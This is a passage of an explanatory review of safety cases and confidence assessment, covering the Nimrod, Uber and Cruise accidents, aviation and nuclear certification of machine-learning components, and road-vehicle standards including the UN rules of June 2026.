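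Defenders also argue that the exercise is useful even if nobody believes the final figure, because it exposes weak points. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought that trying could improve a safety case. In their example, resolving the doubt that new attacks might go unnoticed for weeks would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt that commercial pressure might delay a shutdown would raise it only to 20%. A team could reasonably investigate detection first without believing any of those percentages.

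This is a good reason to estimate confidence in the parts of an argument, but not to approve a system because its overall confidence exceeds some threshold. To justify such approval, Graydon and Holloway want evidence that different people get similar results, that harmless changes to the argument make little difference, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The first test isn't enough alone, since a technique that always reported "medium" would pass it. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing a panel of experts with language models to make estimates more reproducible, but the models can agree and still be wrong.

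### Towards consistent rules

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) try to make the calculations less arbitrary. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, they assign a specific calculation to each kind of link in an argument. They use subjective logic, which is related to Dempster-Shafer theory and divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Assessors can derive an opinion from the number of results for and against a claim. With the usual settings, 18 results for and none against give 18 / (18 + 2) = 90% belief and 10% uncertainty.

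Herd and colleagues calculate confidence in a claim differently depending on whether all its supporting claims must be true, any one of them is enough, or several pieces of evidence bear on the same claim. Because each step of reasoning could be wrong, assessors must also state how strongly they would believe the conclusion if the supporting claims were true, and how strongly if they were false. In a small example with perfect evidence, belief in the main claim was only 86%, because each of the three steps leading to it left 5% uncertainty.

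This would prevent some of the mistakes that Graydon and Holloway found, because a step that needs every claim to be true could no longer use an average. But it wouldn't improve the inputs. Herd and colleagues note that assessors have to supply more opinions as an argument grows, and that several of their calculations assume independent evidence. Safety cases for learned components often violate that assumption, for example when several performance measures come from the same data set.

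Other researchers want to keep updating the confidence figures after deployment. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes one way to do this. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, extends Certus so that belief in a claim can depend on live performance data. A rise in near misses could then lower confidence automatically, if someone had decided in advance which claims the near misses cast doubt on.

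## How arguments for trust have failed in practice

Few people who write and review safety cases use calculations like these. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners from industries such as cars, aviation, defence, rail and nuclear power. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. Some thought a number with no basis in reality was worse than no number. One didn't want to have to explain to a regulator where a figure like 86% came from.

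### What practitioners do instead

All 19 participants relied on some form of peer or independent review. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had compared a case with a checklist, often one based on a published standard. Only five described checking step by step whether an argument's premises support each conclusion. They usually contrasted this with lighter reviews that check spelling, notation and style. One participant thought people trusted peer review more than they should.

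Another participant's company had been writing a safety case for every release of its product. The first time the team deliberately looked for reasons to doubt the argument, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around 12 of which were hard to fix. The team had evidently missed many problems in its earlier cases, but the account doesn't include how many remained or whether any would have hurt someone.

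The most common barrier to assessing confidence was the extra work, which 13 participants mentioned. Twelve complained of inadequate guidance. Nine didn't know how to tell whether an assessment was trustworthy, partly because there is no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. Seven mentioned safety culture, since an assessment can reveal problems that create more work. Only six had used the results to help decide whether to deploy a system.

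Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. But Diemert and colleagues recruited them through their own professional networks, and nobody compared the participants' safety cases with what later happened to the systems.

### How many faults do reviewers miss?

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, searched three real safety cases for faulty reasoning. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, another a radioactive waste store in Switzerland. The third was a preliminary study for a case covering all of Europe's air traffic control. Two reviewers read each case separately and then agreed on which of their objections were real faults:

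| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different faults in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European air traffic control | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Some of the faults were basic. The vertical separation case gave four premises for the claim that flight crews' training was well designed, but three of them showed only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The air traffic control study argued that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was safe, but it left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

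The overlap between the reviewers gives a rough idea of how many faults both missed. In the air traffic control study, reviewer A found four of the eight faults that reviewer B found. If A finds half of all faults, then the ten A found imply a total of about 20. The two reviewers found 14 different faults between them, so both missed about six. This assumes that each reviewer's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Some faults are probably hard for everyone to see, in which case the true number is higher.

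The same calculation would be misleading for the vertical separation case, because reviewer A stopped flagging one repeated mistake after the first few instances. The reviewers found 13 faults of other kinds, and none was on both lists.

Greenwell and colleagues wanted to collect faults, not to measure reviewers' accuracy, and they had no list of correct answers. A better way to measure accuracy would be to plant known faults in otherwise good safety cases, then count how many each reviewer finds and how many false alarms each raises.

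Reviewers could use a test like this to decide how far to rely on software. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposed automating the search for fallacies because manual review requires expensive expertise. A language model can now read a long safety case in minutes and comment on every step. Before relying on its comments, a reviewer would need to know what share of planted faults it catches. Its agreement with human reviewers would be a poor substitute, since human reviewers agree so little with each other. The model would also add little if it missed the same faults that people miss, just as a second neural network adds little if it fails on the same images as the first.

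### Nimrod: documenting what everyone believed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the fire broke out in a part of the fuselage the crew couldn't reach. Fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the aircraft and met a hot-air duct. If so, the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed.

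*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why nobody had noticed the danger. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft by 2005. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of its errors:

| Statement in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
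| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing from some parts and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

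If the leak rate was meant to apply to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night.

The organisations involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and that premise failed. They thought they were writing down something they already knew, so they had little reason to check it. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot-air duct was among them.

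A reviewer who checked only the logic could easily have passed the argument about fire, and so could a language model that read only the document. If an area has a working suppression system, it is reasonable to conclude that a fire there is less dangerous. To find the error, somebody had to look at the aircraft or ask the people who flew and repaired it. But operators at RAF Kinloss didn't know the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

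In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's decision to accept 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. The new authority found that people still too often treated a safety case as a store of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. After commissioning research that reported in 2016, it rewrote its guidance to put the argument first and to cover the aircraft's whole life.

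### Uber: relying on a driver who wasn't watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019), so its argument for testing on public roads has to be inferred from how it ran the tests. Uber expected the software to make mistakes and relied on the person in the driver's seat to correct them.

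The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official accident report, gives the sequence:

1. From 5.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.
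2. At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that she was in the car's path. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms.
3. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe.
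4. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The system would have passed a test of only whether its sensors had found an object in the road, but it failed to predict where the woman would go. The software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from crossings. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and tracking their movement, but it never classified her as one.

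The delay mattered too. Judging by its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. If they had taken a third of a second to act, the car would have hit her at about 21 mph.

The driver was streaming a television show and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A person could therefore have acted as the safeguard, but Uber had little evidence that its drivers were watching the road. It rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras, though a sample would have shown how often drivers looked away. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had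 also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing failures. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. After the crash, it made the Volvo system available again, brought back the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. It changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is good evidence that the company fixed this fault, but weak evidence of how the software would handle a pedestrian who was unusual in some other way.

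### Cruise: what happens after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. In a statement, Cruise described the taxi's collision with her as unavoidable and explained that the car had classified it as a side impact instead of a frontal one.

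After a minor collision, pulling over is usually safer than blocking traffic. The argument failed because it assumed the software could tell when pulling over was safe, and the software was badly wrong about where the person was. An argument that covers only how a car avoids collisions would miss this hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly and overlooking the people and organisations around it.

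In this case, the organisations included the regulators, who depended on Cruise to tell them what had happened. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. But Cruise didn't mention it in its initial meetings with state and federal regulators. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", assuming that officials would ask about anything important. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Company leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the first collision.

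The evidence doesn't point to a consistent plan to hide the dragging. The federal road safety regulator received the full video within hours, and Cruise employees said they discussed the dragging fully with the city's police, fire and transport departments. However, Cruise and its owner, General Motors, commissioned the investigation. Quinn Emanuel didn't interview any regulators, couldn't establish which video California's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen, and didn't examine whether the cars were safe.

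The department said it learned about the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. Fortune (2024) reports that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Regulators' trust in a system can't be warranted if bad news about it doesn't reach them.

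### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. People asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. Leveson would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave similarly complained that safety cases tend to be self-fulfilling prophecies.

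Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, accepts that safety cases can go wrong but thinks that challenging them can correct the errors. According to the Military Aviation Authority's summary, he argues that a healthy system needs somebody who will objectively question a case's claims and assumptions. Only a strong case will survive this. Kelly warns that people often overlook the skills needed to criticise a case.

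There isn't much evidence for either position. Nimrod fits Leveson's description closely, but the same organisations might have been just as careless if someone had asked them to list the aircraft's dangers. Nimrod is also a problem for Kelly's position, because its safety case did go through independent scrutiny, which failed. The experience of the company that found 25 problems supports the view that deliberate doubt is useful, but the account is one participant's recollection. It also gives some support to Leveson, since the company had missed those problems while arguing for safety. Uber's example suggests that getting rid of safety cases wouldn't be enough, because a company can rely on an untested assumption without writing any argument.

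A similar dispute has started over advanced AI. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, starting early enough to influence the design. In their view, much of the work on AI safety cases is open to this criticism because it aims to justify a finished model. They also note that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, considered and rejected "risk cases", a proposed replacement for safety cases.

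Researchers could test the central claim by giving several teams the same system, with hazards known only to the researchers, and asking half to argue that it is safe and half to find out why it might not be. They could then add an independent reviewer to some teams in each half and compare how many hazards the teams found.

Accident inquiries can't settle the question, because they examine only the failures. The fact that 40% of Nimrod's hazards were still open would be a useful warning sign only if the figure were much lower for aircraft that never had such an accident. Greenwell and colleagues found faults in all three of the safety cases they examined, and they hadn't chosen any of them because of an accident. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make the bad premise look more obvious than it was.

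When a reviewer persuades a company to move a valve and this prevents a fire, nobody holds an inquiry. Companies also tend to keep their safety cases confidential, so outsiders rarely learn about these successes. Regulators could collect some of the missing data by recording what reviewers found in every safety case, including those they approved, and comparing those records with later incidents.

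## Aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations can't wait for accidents to show which systems deserve trust. A single failure can kill hundreds of people or force whole towns to move, and operating experience builds up too slowly to reveal the risk beforehand. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. A common target for new reactors is less than one severe core-damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years. By the 3/p rule, supporting a claim that reactors meet this target would take 300,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or nearly 700 years of operation for today's roughly 440 reactors.

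Both industries therefore want a justification before a system enters service. In aviation, developers mostly have to show that they followed a process the authorities accepted in advance. In nuclear power, especially in Britain, the operator has to argue that a particular plant is safe.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities classify failures by their worst effect. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. On a large airliner, each type of catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. European and American guidance derives this figure as follows:

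1. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of them were due to failures of the aircraft's systems, which is one in 10 million hours.
3. An airliner might have about 100 different ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe.
4. Dividing the allowance equally gives each of them one in a billion hours.

No single failure may cause a catastrophe either, however unlikely it is.

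Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor will break from the records of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out. It fails because of mistakes in its design, and testing can't show that such failures are as rare as one in a billion hours. Authorities therefore require more rigorous development when the consequences of failure are worse. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has five levels. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives that developers must meet at each:

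| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Guideline frequency for a large airliner, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | None |

The third and fourth columns measure different things. Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, and DO-178C doesn't claim that it does. People trust the process largely because the aircraft software developed under it has a good record.

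The system also depends on somebody judging the consequences correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, a flight control function on the 737 MAX, as only "major" in normal flight. US accident investigators explained in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. MCAS used no machine learning, but the same mistake could put a learned component at too low a level.

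### Tracing requirements to code

Suppose the software has to warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Developers turn this into detailed, low-level requirements that specify which sensor readings to compare, and then write code to meet them. DO-178C requires them to record the links between the requirements and the code in both directions. These links show which requirements have not been implemented, and which code has no requirement behind it and so may do something nobody wanted.

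Tests then have to cover both the requirements and the code. If some lines never run during tests of the requirements, either the tests are incomplete or the lines shouldn't be there. At level A, tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three cases are enough for the landing gear warning: low with the gear up (a warning), high with the gear up (no warning), and low with the gear down (no warning).

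Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined how a neural network would fare. They assume that developers finish training the network before installation and then treat the trained network as the low-level requirements for the code that runs it. The biggest problems are:

| What DO-178C requires | What happens with a neural network |
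|---|---|
| Trace low-level requirements to higher ones | Nobody can say which requirement a particular parameter implements |
| Review low-level requirements for accuracy and consistency | Reviewers can't understand millions of parameters |
| Show that tests cover the low-level requirements | Nobody can say which tests would exercise which part of the learned behaviour |
| Show that tests cover the structure of the code | One randomly chosen input can run all the code |

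The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because the developers technically meet the objective. In conventional software, unusual behaviour often has its own lines of code, and a coverage test shows whether those lines have run. A neural network runs the same arithmetic on every input, so full coverage is almost no evidence of how it will behave on a new one.

Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a network can meet every objective at level D. That level has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code, so the problems in the table don't arise. Developers still have to write high-level requirements and test the finished software against them. The argument works because authorities never required insight into software whose failure has only minor effects, so it doesn't extend to level A.

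### A neural network that recommends an altitude

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with applications where failures matter least. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, keeps the existing safety regulations, which require a system to do its job without creating an unacceptable hazard. The roadmap accepts that the usual methods of showing this are inadequate for learned components, so companies and the FAA are to work out new ones project by project. For a small drone, the FAA thinks level D might be enough even for a system that could cause a loss of control.

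The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Each new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance before anyone uses it. That is impossible for a system that changes in flight, so the FAA treats learning AI as a research topic. The FAA also deliberately avoids mentioning trust in AI, because it wants designers to stay responsible and doesn't want pilots to think of software as a colleague.

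Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, took an early project through this process. Its network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (Cofer works for Collins), the company documented the network's design, its intended operating conditions, the origin of its data, the training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved a paper setting out how evidence of this kind could show compliance. The network is at level D because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation.

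The approval covers the method of compliance, so it sets a precedent for what evidence counts but doesn't show how well the network performs in service. Collins deliberately chose an easy case. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes a Collins engineer, Kyle Ford, who told a conference panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". The work with the FAA still took more than a year.

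The task was also easy because the network replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers should be able to calculate the right answer for as many test cases as they like. They can't do that for a camera system that looks for obstacles on a runway, because people have to label the images and might miss the same obstacles as the network.

### EASA's trustworthiness framework

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the opposite approach, writing general guidance before approving applications. The guidance centres on learning assurance, which extends conventional development assurance to data and training. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and works on new inputs.

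Many of the steps that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe resemble those of AMLAS, such as checking the data, testing on separate data and making sure the model still works on the aircraft's computer. Developers also have to put a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. This requirement is very demanding, and EASA has supported a research project, MLEAP, on practical ways to meet it. If developers can't fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

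Learning assurance is only part of a wider framework. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists three other themes: transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics and societal acceptance. It also divides AI into four levels according to the role of the human user:

| AI level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
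| 1 | Helps people to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The AI levels are separate from assurance levels A to E. An AI instrument that showed pilots whether the aircraft was banking would only assist them, which puts it at AI level 1. A false reading in cloud could still cause a crash, so it might need assurance level A.

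For the same reason, keeping a person involved doesn't make a system safe. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants that person to have a workable role, including training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover, and it tells authorities to ask whether the role is realistic when something goes wrong. The mammography experiments support this, since readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI tool missed when they worked with it. Boeing's assumption about pilots is an even closer parallel.

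Much of the framework is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed AI rules, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for systems at AI levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation.

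In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, the guidance on which it bases its expectations. The new issue adds reinforcement learning (training by reward), symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge) and level 3. EASA notes that at level 3 the human user may be elsewhere or not present at all.

EASA applies the guidance to individual projects through special conditions. In the previous issue, from 2024, EASA tried parts of the guidance on several examples, including a camera system that guides landings and an automatic taxiing system it studied with Boeing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only systems trained on labelled examples before use, and will accept no learned component at assurance level A or B.

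### A standard that isn't finished

Aircraft makers sell worldwide, so they want one standard that both authorities accept, as both accept DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on one since 2019. It will be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments on the first SAE ballot and a target date of June 2026. The committee missed that target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, its page for the working group, lists the standard as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

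The first edition will cover aircraft and air traffic control, but only models trained on labelled examples and fixed before use, and only up to level C. It will leave out information security and human factors. The committee plans a later edition to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

The committee explains the limit at level C as a precaution against the unknowns of a new technology. The time needed for testing is another reason to stop there. By the 3/p rule, 300,000 hours of representative testing without a failure would support a rate of one in 100,000 hours, the guideline for a major failure. A hundred test rigs could complete those hours in about four months. At level B they would need 34 years, and at level A more than 3,000. Above level C, assessors would therefore have to rely mainly on evidence other than tests, which they lack for neural networks.

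The FAA has a more basic objection to the draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it worries about the emphasis on how developers build a model, and would rather evaluate the finished product. It has told companies to set requirements for six characteristics of each trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the data
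- how it behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- its expected statistical error when it makes predictions
- the level of confidence in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This is a sensible correction, because development records like those of AMLAS can't show how often a particular model fails. But a model can also score well on data that leave out a dangerous situation. To check for that, an assessor has to look at how developers chose and collected the data, which is part of the development process. Assessors therefore need evidence about both the process and the model's performance, and the disagreement is about which should come first.

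EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for the agency's own rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on FAA research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Two lines of argument for a nuclear plant

In Britain, the company that operates a nuclear site must write the site's safety case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) challenge it. ONR publishes the principles its inspectors use but mostly lets operators decide how to meet them. Operators must also reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting a numerical target isn't enough if an affordable improvement would make the plant safer.

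For safety systems that depend on software, ONR's principles call for two lines of argument. The first, "production excellence", is that the developers followed good standards, managed quality properly and tested thoroughly. The second, "independent confidence-building", comes from people outside the development team, who examine the finished software and assess the testing. The operator has to find and compensate for any weaknesses in the first line.

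Engineers used a mathematical analysis tool to compare the program in Sizewell B's main shutdown system with its specification, in addition to the developers' own checks. They also compared the compiled program with the original code, in case compiling had introduced mistakes.

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims…* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright used a Bayesian network that combined testing with verification to study how much a second line of argument adds. In one plausible example, the second line cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they found other cases in which entirely favourable evidence from a second line lowered confidence. This can happen when the evidence casts doubt on an assumption both lines share. For instance, a very long run of perfect test results may suggest that the program checking the results can't detect failures.

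Both lines are harder to build for a neural network. There is little established good practice to cite in the first line, and the network has no complete specification for outsiders to check it against. They can test it, but if they use the developers' data, both lines depend on those data being representative. An independent team would need to collect its own data, and for rare reactor faults there may be almost none outside simulators.

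The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets more detailed requirements, and its staff review a safety analysis submitted by the applicant. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission also sets requirements but lets operators argue that they can meet the purpose of a requirement by other means. In all three countries, the operator remains responsible for showing that its plant is safe.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

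In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends starting from existing safety and security principles and considering human factors and the system's whole life cycle. How much scrutiny a system needs depends on what could happen if it fails and how much it does without human involvement. The regulators don't expect standards specific to nuclear AI to keep up with the technology, so operators can't wait for an equivalent of DO-178C.

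The NRC had already proposed a scale in its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. It runs from AI that gives people information, through AI that makes recommendations and AI that acts under supervision, to full autonomy. The scale resembles EASA's and has the same limitation, because a system that only gives information can still lead operators into a dangerous decision.

ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates the environmental effects of nuclear sites in England, also ran a trial in which regulators and companies discussed two possible uses of AI before anyone applied for permission. One was helping to assess the structural integrity of plant components, and the other was controlling robots in confined spaces. Robots could keep workers away from radiation, so refusing to use them also carries a safety risk.

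Power companies have mostly begun by using AI for work that doesn't directly control the reactor. For example, the Diablo Canyon power station in California introduced a generative AI tool in 2024 to help staff search its huge collection of technical documents. Other uses include sorting reports of equipment problems and predicting when parts will need maintenance. In all these cases, conventional protection systems that don't depend on the AI's output are still responsible for shutting down the reactor.

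Even these uses need some care. If a search tool fails to find an old report of cracks in a pipe, an engineer may approve a repair that doesn't deal with them. The engineer could search in other ways, but has less reason to when the tool usually works. Whether a use is separate from safety depends on what people do with the AI's output as well as what the AI can control.

### An agreed process or a case for one plant

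An agreed process lets a manufacturer know in advance what evidence the authority will accept. It also suits a product with thousands of identical copies that fly between countries, because the argument need not be repeated for every aircraft or national authority. Its weakness is that it leaves largely unstated why following it should produce safe software. For example, a neural network can achieve full code coverage even though this shows little about its behaviour, which depends on learned weights. A reviewer who only checks compliance, without asking what the coverage was supposed to show, has no reason to object.

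A safety case has to state that reasoning. It can also cover a new technology before a standard exists, and the particular equipment, staff and surroundings of one site. But it needs a regulator with enough expertise to challenge the operator. Independent review isn't always enough, as the Nimrod's safety case showed. Inspectors may also accept different arguments, which makes the outcome harder for an operator to predict.

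The two approaches overlap. ONR's first line of argument relies heavily on compliance with standards, and aviation has moved some way towards the nuclear approach for machine learning. Collins couldn't cite a finished standard for neural networks, so it had to persuade the FAA that its evidence was suitable for one particular function. The industry hopes to turn agreements like this into a standard that others can follow. But it will have to establish which parts of the original reasoning still apply, because a future network may not have a conventional algorithm to check it against or a pilot with time to ignore its advice.

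## Road vehicles

Aviation and nuclear regulators need most of their evidence before a system enters service. Road regulators can learn far more from use, because human drivers crash often enough to provide a comparison. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles. On the city streets where driverless taxis work, crashes with serious injuries happen at roughly twenty times that rate, and drivers cause about three insurance claims for property damage per million miles. By the 3/p rule, showing that a self-driving car does at least as well as people takes 275 million miles without a death, but only about 13 million without a serious injury or one million without a property claim.

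A few hundred driverless taxis can cover 13 million miles in a year, but someone has to allow the first ones onto the road before there is any driving record.

### What the vehicle standards cover

Four standards help engineers to make that initial case, and each deals with a different way for it to fail:

| Standard | What it asks for | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Rating of hazards, and development and testing to match | Faults in electronics and software | A coding error stops the brakes from responding |
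| ISO 21448 | A search for situations the design can't handle, before and after sale | A working system that isn't good enough | The camera can't make out a pedestrian in the dark |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument for the safety of AI components | Weaknesses specific to AI | The training data contain no wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that others can examine | Gaps in the whole argument | Nobody considered what happens after a collision |

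Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The ratings determine how rigorous the engineers' work has to be, much as assurance levels do in aviation. A fault that an attentive driver could control can call for more rigorous work in a driverless taxi, because nobody is there to take over. Salako and Muhammad note that the standard also requires evidence about individual software components.

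The Honda that drove into a dummy wearing reflective strips may have had no fault in the ISO 26262 sense, since its camera, computer and brakes could all have worked as designed. ISO 21448 covers such cases, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to components that use AI.

None of the four specifies how many crashes are acceptable. A company can produce all the documents the four require without arguing that its car is safe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that carmakers used to make their safety case by gathering such documents, and that this is no longer enough for automated driving.

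### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, meaning systems that do all the driving within their operating domain. The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a model before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which each decide whether to write it into national law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise what manufacturers must do:

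- run an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures covering the vehicle's whole life
- test in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads
- submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- record driving data, report critical events promptly and send the authority safety figures every year

The rules also assume that cars don't go on learning while they drive.

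Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The rules contain few tests that a car can pass or fail, so much depends on the safety case. The safety case has three parts in the draft that went out for comment in January: a description of the system, a safety concept, and claims supported by arguments and evidence. Some of the driving requirements are absolute. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Other requirements are vague, such as the one that manufacturers deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, for which the draft doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough. The regulation leaves the manufacturer and the assessor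 with the old problem of showing that a list of hazards is complete.

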